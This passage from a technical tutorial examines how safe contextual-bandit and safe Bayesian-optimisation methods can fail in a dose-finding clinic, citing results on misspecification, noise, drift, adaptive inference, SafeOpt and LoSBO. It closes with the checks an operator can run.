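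Without a correction, more data can make the test more likely to pass an unsafe dose. Suppose a dose has a true gap of −0.05, but the best-fitting model gives it a gap of 0.05. With noise of 0.25, a single planned test at the 5% level passes this dose 26% of the time with 25 patients, 64% with 100 and 99% with 400.

### When the inputs are wrong

If the noise is larger than the clinic assumed, the error bars are too narrow. In a single planned test, noise with twice the assumed standard deviation raises the false acceptance rate for borderline doses from 5% to 21%. The whole-run guarantee is even more sensitive. The clinic's β of 2 was enough for $R = 0.25$, but if the right value of $R$ is 0.3, the same β guarantees only an 81% chance that the confidence event holds. The guaranteed chance falls to 16% at $R = 0.35$, and at $R = 0.5$ there is no guarantee. The real chance may be much higher,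 but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Setting the bound $S$ on the weights too low also makes β too small, though by a fixed amount.

Change over time is harder to handle because old results keep their full weight. Suppose 1,000 patients have taken a dose with a gap of 0.1, and then a new formulation of the drug lowers the gap to −0.1. Assume also that the dose has its own feature, that β stays at 2, and that the scores match their expected values. About 280 more patients then receive the dose before it fails the test. If the clinic used only the latest 100 results, the error bar would be 0.2, and the dose would have failed even before the change.

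The worst case may be when the recorded scores leave out the harm. Suppose 20% of patients on a new dose feel too ill to return for their follow-up visit and would have scored 0.2 on average. The others return and average 0.55, which is 0.05 above the required level of 0.5. The true average across all patients is 0.48, but no amount of data from returning patients can reveal this.

### Ordinary intervals on data from a bandit

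Unlike the whole-run error bars, many analyses run after an experiment don't allow for doses chosen based on earlier scores. An ordinary 95% interval relies on the estimate's standardised error being roughly normal. Khamaru and colleagues found that this can fail when a bandit algorithm controls how much data is collected on each action.

Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, fix this by giving each result the weight

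$$W_t = \sqrt{\frac{\pi^{\text{fix}}(a_t)}{\pi_t(a_t)}},$$

where $\pi_t(a_t)$ is the probability with which the bandit chose the action it played, and $\pi^{\text{fix}}$ is a set of probabilities fixed in advance, such as one half for each of two actions. Without weights, an action adds $\pi_t(a)\sigma^2$ to the variance in each round, which depends on everything that happened before. With them, it adds $\pi_t(a) W_t^2 \sigma^2 = \pi^{\text{fix}}(a)\sigma^2$, the same amount every time. They simulated 1,000 rounds of Thompson sampling with two equally good actions, and the weighted estimate's standardised error was much closer to normal than the ordinary one.

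These weights stabilise the variance, but the method still needs a correct model. Its intervals are also valid only for large samples and at a single time fixed in advance, so they cannot replace the error bars in a test that runs every round.

When the model is wrong, the fit also depends on the bandit's choices, because they determine where the data lie, and a straight line fitted to a curve changes with the location of the data. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, use full inverse propensity weights, $1/\pi_t$, as in the evaluation of a policy from old records. The fitted line then approaches the best straight-line summary of the whole population, whatever policy collected the data. This is useful for a scientist who wants to know how a treatment effect varies on average with some feature, but the line can still be wrong for individual patients,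 so the clinic would still need $\varepsilon$ in its threshold.

Inverse weights also require every action to have some chance of being played, but a strict safety test rules out any action that fails it. In Guo and Xu's main simulations, the contextual policies gave each action a probability of at least 5%. A clinic that did this would knowingly give some patients unsafe doses.

### Policies that do not settle down

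Guo and Xu show that a wrong model can also keep a policy from settling on one pattern of behaviour. In their example, the context is −4 or 1 with equal probability. One action earns 1/2 on average in both contexts, and the other earns 1/12 in both. The learner wrongly assumes that reward equals a slope times the context, with no starting value. If a share $q$ of an action's results come from context −4 and its true average reward is $c$, the fitted slope is about

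$$c\,\frac{1-5q}{1+15q}.$$

Suppose the learner plays the better action 99% of the time in context 1 and 1% of the time in context −4. The action's estimated slope is then about 0.41, so the model predicts a reward of 0.41 in context 1 and −1.65 in context −4. The learner therefore keeps avoiding the action in context −4, even though it would earn 1/2 there. If the two percentages are swapped, the learner keeps avoiding the action in context 1 for the same reason.

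Guo and Xu ran an upper confidence bound algorithm on this problem 2,500 times, for 10,000 rounds each, with every action given at least a 1% chance of being played. Runs settled near one pattern or the other, depending on chance in the early rounds. The inverse-weighted estimate still approached the right value, but its errors followed a mixture of two distributions, so ordinary confidence intervals were invalid. In a safety test, underestimating an action's reward causes the test to reject a safe action, while underestimating its cost would cause it to accept an unsafe one.

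A policy can also alternate between good and bad. In *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021) fitted a linear model to a problem in which one action earns 1 when the context is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise, while the other always earns 0.5. The algorithm refits its model at intervals, using only the latest batch of data. After a good fit, it plays the first action almost only where that action earns 1. The next batch then contains few cases where it earns nothing, and the model fitted to that batch leads to many mistakes. Those mistakes produce more balanced data, which leads to another good fit. Over 50 simulations, average regret fell at first and then rose again.

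Guo and Xu prove that some policies do settle even when the model is wrong. These include common algorithms that ignore the context, under suitable exploration schedules, and policies whose probabilities change gradually with the estimated rewards. In five simulated environments, 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time when the data came from random choice or from gradual policies. In a simulator based on HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of prompts to exercise, coverage was about 95% for all four policies tested. A safety test changes a dose's probability abruptly when the dose passes or fails, so these results don't directly apply to it.

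### A random draw in place of an error bar

Some practical methods have no proof of safety even when their model is right. One example is TS-ASC, an algorithm by Daulton and colleagues. In each round, it randomly draws one model from the posterior, the distribution of models that remain plausible given the data. It keeps every action whose safety metric under that model is at least $(1-\alpha)$ times that of the baseline action, then plays the one with the highest reward under the same model. The baseline always passes because the metric is positive, so there is always an action to play.

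Testing a draw protects much less against unsafe actions than testing with an error bar. Suppose an action has a true gap of −0.1, the required level is known, and both the estimate and the draw have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The action passes with probability $\Phi(-0.1/(0.1\sqrt2))$, or 24%. It would pass 16% of the time if the test compared the estimated gap with zero, and 0.4% of the time with the 5% threshold. The system also makes a new draw every round, so the action gets another chance to pass each time.

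In Daulton and colleagues' 1,000 simulated problems, TS-ASC occasionally broke the per-round limit at every value of $\alpha$, somewhat more often early on. Its final policy met the limit with high probability. Of the two error-bar algorithms described earlier, the per-round one had far higher regret, and the running-total one broke the per-round limit more often. Daulton and colleagues suggest using a stricter $\alpha$ in the algorithm than the application requires. They have no theorem for how much stricter it should be, and expect that a proof would need the reward and the safety metric to be correlated.

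Daulton and colleagues also ran TS-ASC on video uploads at Facebook, where it chose among four quality levels using 39 features of the video, device and connection. Every version of ordinary Thompson sampling they tried made uploads less reliable, but many settings of TS-ASC improved both quality and reliability. They measured reliability as an average over uploads, so the result does not show that the limit held for each kind of upload. They found the good settings through live A/B tests, and some of the settings they tried reduced reliability, so a clinic could not tune a safety test that way.

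### A neural network that learns the spread of outcomes

Ayala-Romero, Garcia-Saavedra and Costa-Perez (2023), in *Risk-Aware Continuous Control with Neural Contextual Bandits*, train one neural network to predict the reward and another for each cost. The cost networks predict percentiles of the outcome as well as its average. A further network, the actor, chooses an action from a continuous range to maximise

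$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \sum_j \max\{\,q_j - \tau_j,\; 0\,\},$$

where $q_j$ is a high percentile of cost $j$, such as the 99.5th, and $\tau_j$ is its ceiling. This is a penalty and not a test. The actor always returns an action, and when every action would exceed a ceiling it aims for the best trade-off between reward and excess cost. The percentile allows for variation between outcomes, as the buffer of Dragazis and Pacchiano does. But it contains no allowance for a lack of data, so the network can be badly wrong about an action it has rarely tried. The method also adds random noise to its actions during training.

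The researchers compared this method, RANCB, with a practical version of SafeOpt that has no Lipschitz constant. When the data are noisy or the error bars are wide, there may be no action that passes SafeOpt's safety test, not even a fallback. The researchers modified SafeOpt to play the action with the smallest estimated total violation in that case, so it is then no longer applying a safety test. This version of SafeOpt also needed 1,000 random samples to tune its kernels, and its initial safe set came from the simulator's true formulas.

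After training, RANCB with the 99.5th percentile had the smallest average violation at all five noise levels. Using the median instead earned more reward but caused more violations. For SafeOpt, the researchers chose the β with the fewest violations at each noise level, and this value fell from 90 to 2 as the noise grew. An operator without a simulator could find these values only by causing violations.

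In another test, on a 5G mobile network, RANCB decided every 100 milliseconds how to divide signals between slow, efficient processors and fast, power-hungry ones. Its shortfall from the reliability target was close to zero, and it used 8.5% more power on average than a version that learned only averages. SafeOpt was too slow to run. These figures come from 500 decisions made after 1,500 training rounds, so they don't show how safe the method is while it learns.

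### Convenient constants

In the Gaussian process example, the clinic multiplied the standard deviation by 2, which is a rule of thumb. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) object in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that such shortcuts void the safety guarantee. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used one, often a constant of 2, 3 or 4.

The experiment measured the consequences on 100 random functions, with 10,000 runs of 20 rounds on each. The norm bound in the table is the operator's limit on the size and roughness of the function. Its true value was 10. Final performance is scaled so that 0% is the safety limit and 100% is the function's maximum.

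| Method | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

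For β = 2, the violation rate on the worst function is seven times the average. The average looks tolerable, but an operator doesn't know in advance which kind of function they have. Valid error bars removed the violations but left almost a third of runs stuck at the start.

Fiedler and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, Real-β-SafeOpt, calculates the multiplier from the data with the kernel version of the 2011 formula:

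$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\det(I + K_t/\lambda)}}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Here $K_t$ contains the kernel values between past points, and $B$ is the norm bound. This produced the third row of the table. But Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive $B$ from practical knowledge in realistic problems. Setting $B$ too low brings back violations, and setting it very high stops exploration.

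Their other remedy, LoSBO, removes the Gaussian process from the safety test. The operator supplies a bound $L$ on how fast the function can change and a bound $E$ on the noise in any single result. An action $a$ passes if some earlier action $a_i$ gave a result $y_i$ with

$$y_i - E - L\,d(a_i, a) \ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the actions and $h$ is the required level. The true value at $a_i$ is at least $y_i - E$, and it can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so every action that passes is safe with certainty. The Gaussian process now only decides which safe action to try next, and a bad choice of kernel can slow the search but not cause a violation.

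LoSBO did best in the table partly because the conditions suited it. The noise never exceeded 0.01, and the researchers calculated $L$ from the true function. LoSBO does not average results, so it needs each result to be precise. In the clinic, one patient's score might exceed the expected score by 0.5. Even a perfect score of 1 would then certify an expected score of only 0.5, which leaves no margin for changing the dose. Fiedler and colleagues also have not proved that LoSBO explores well.

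*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) also acknowledges that its safety statement depends in practice on the choice and calibration of the kernel. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) propose learning the prior from data instead of designing it by hand. The assumption then becomes that these data resemble the new problem. Zhang, Park and Simeone's method needs no assumption about the function, but it allows violations at a chosen rate.

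### What an operator can check

The easiest check is to repeat each test with less favourable inputs. For the patient with healthy kidneys, the high dose passed with a margin of 0.017. It would fail if $R$ were above about 0.28 or the model could be wrong by more than 0.017 for that patient. A doctor can use those two numbers to judge whether the pass is worth acting on. This check covers only the assumptions that someone thought to vary.

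The clinic can also compare predicted and actual scores for groups of patients, such as those with impaired kidneys. To detect a prediction error of 0.05, with the rates of false alarms and missed errors both at 5%, it needs about 271 patients in the group. If it repeats the comparison as data arrive, it needs error bars that cover every round, and therefore more patients. The comparison covers only doses patients have taken, while the most dangerous errors concern doses the test is about to pass for the first time.

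An automatic alarm can limit the damage. The algorithm of Krishnamurthy and colleagues monitors average reward and, if it drops unexpectedly, returns to an earlier policy that performed well. It works even when the size of the model's error is unknown. A clinic could monitor its safety scores in the same way and return to the standard dose if they worsened unexpectedly. But the alarm goes off only after patients have had worse results, and an average can hide harm to a small group.

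Even if none of 250 independent simulation runs has a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level, and this bound applies only to the simulated problem. To learn whether its score fails to capture some harms, the clinic needs information from outside the system. It could phone a random sample of patients, including those who never came back.
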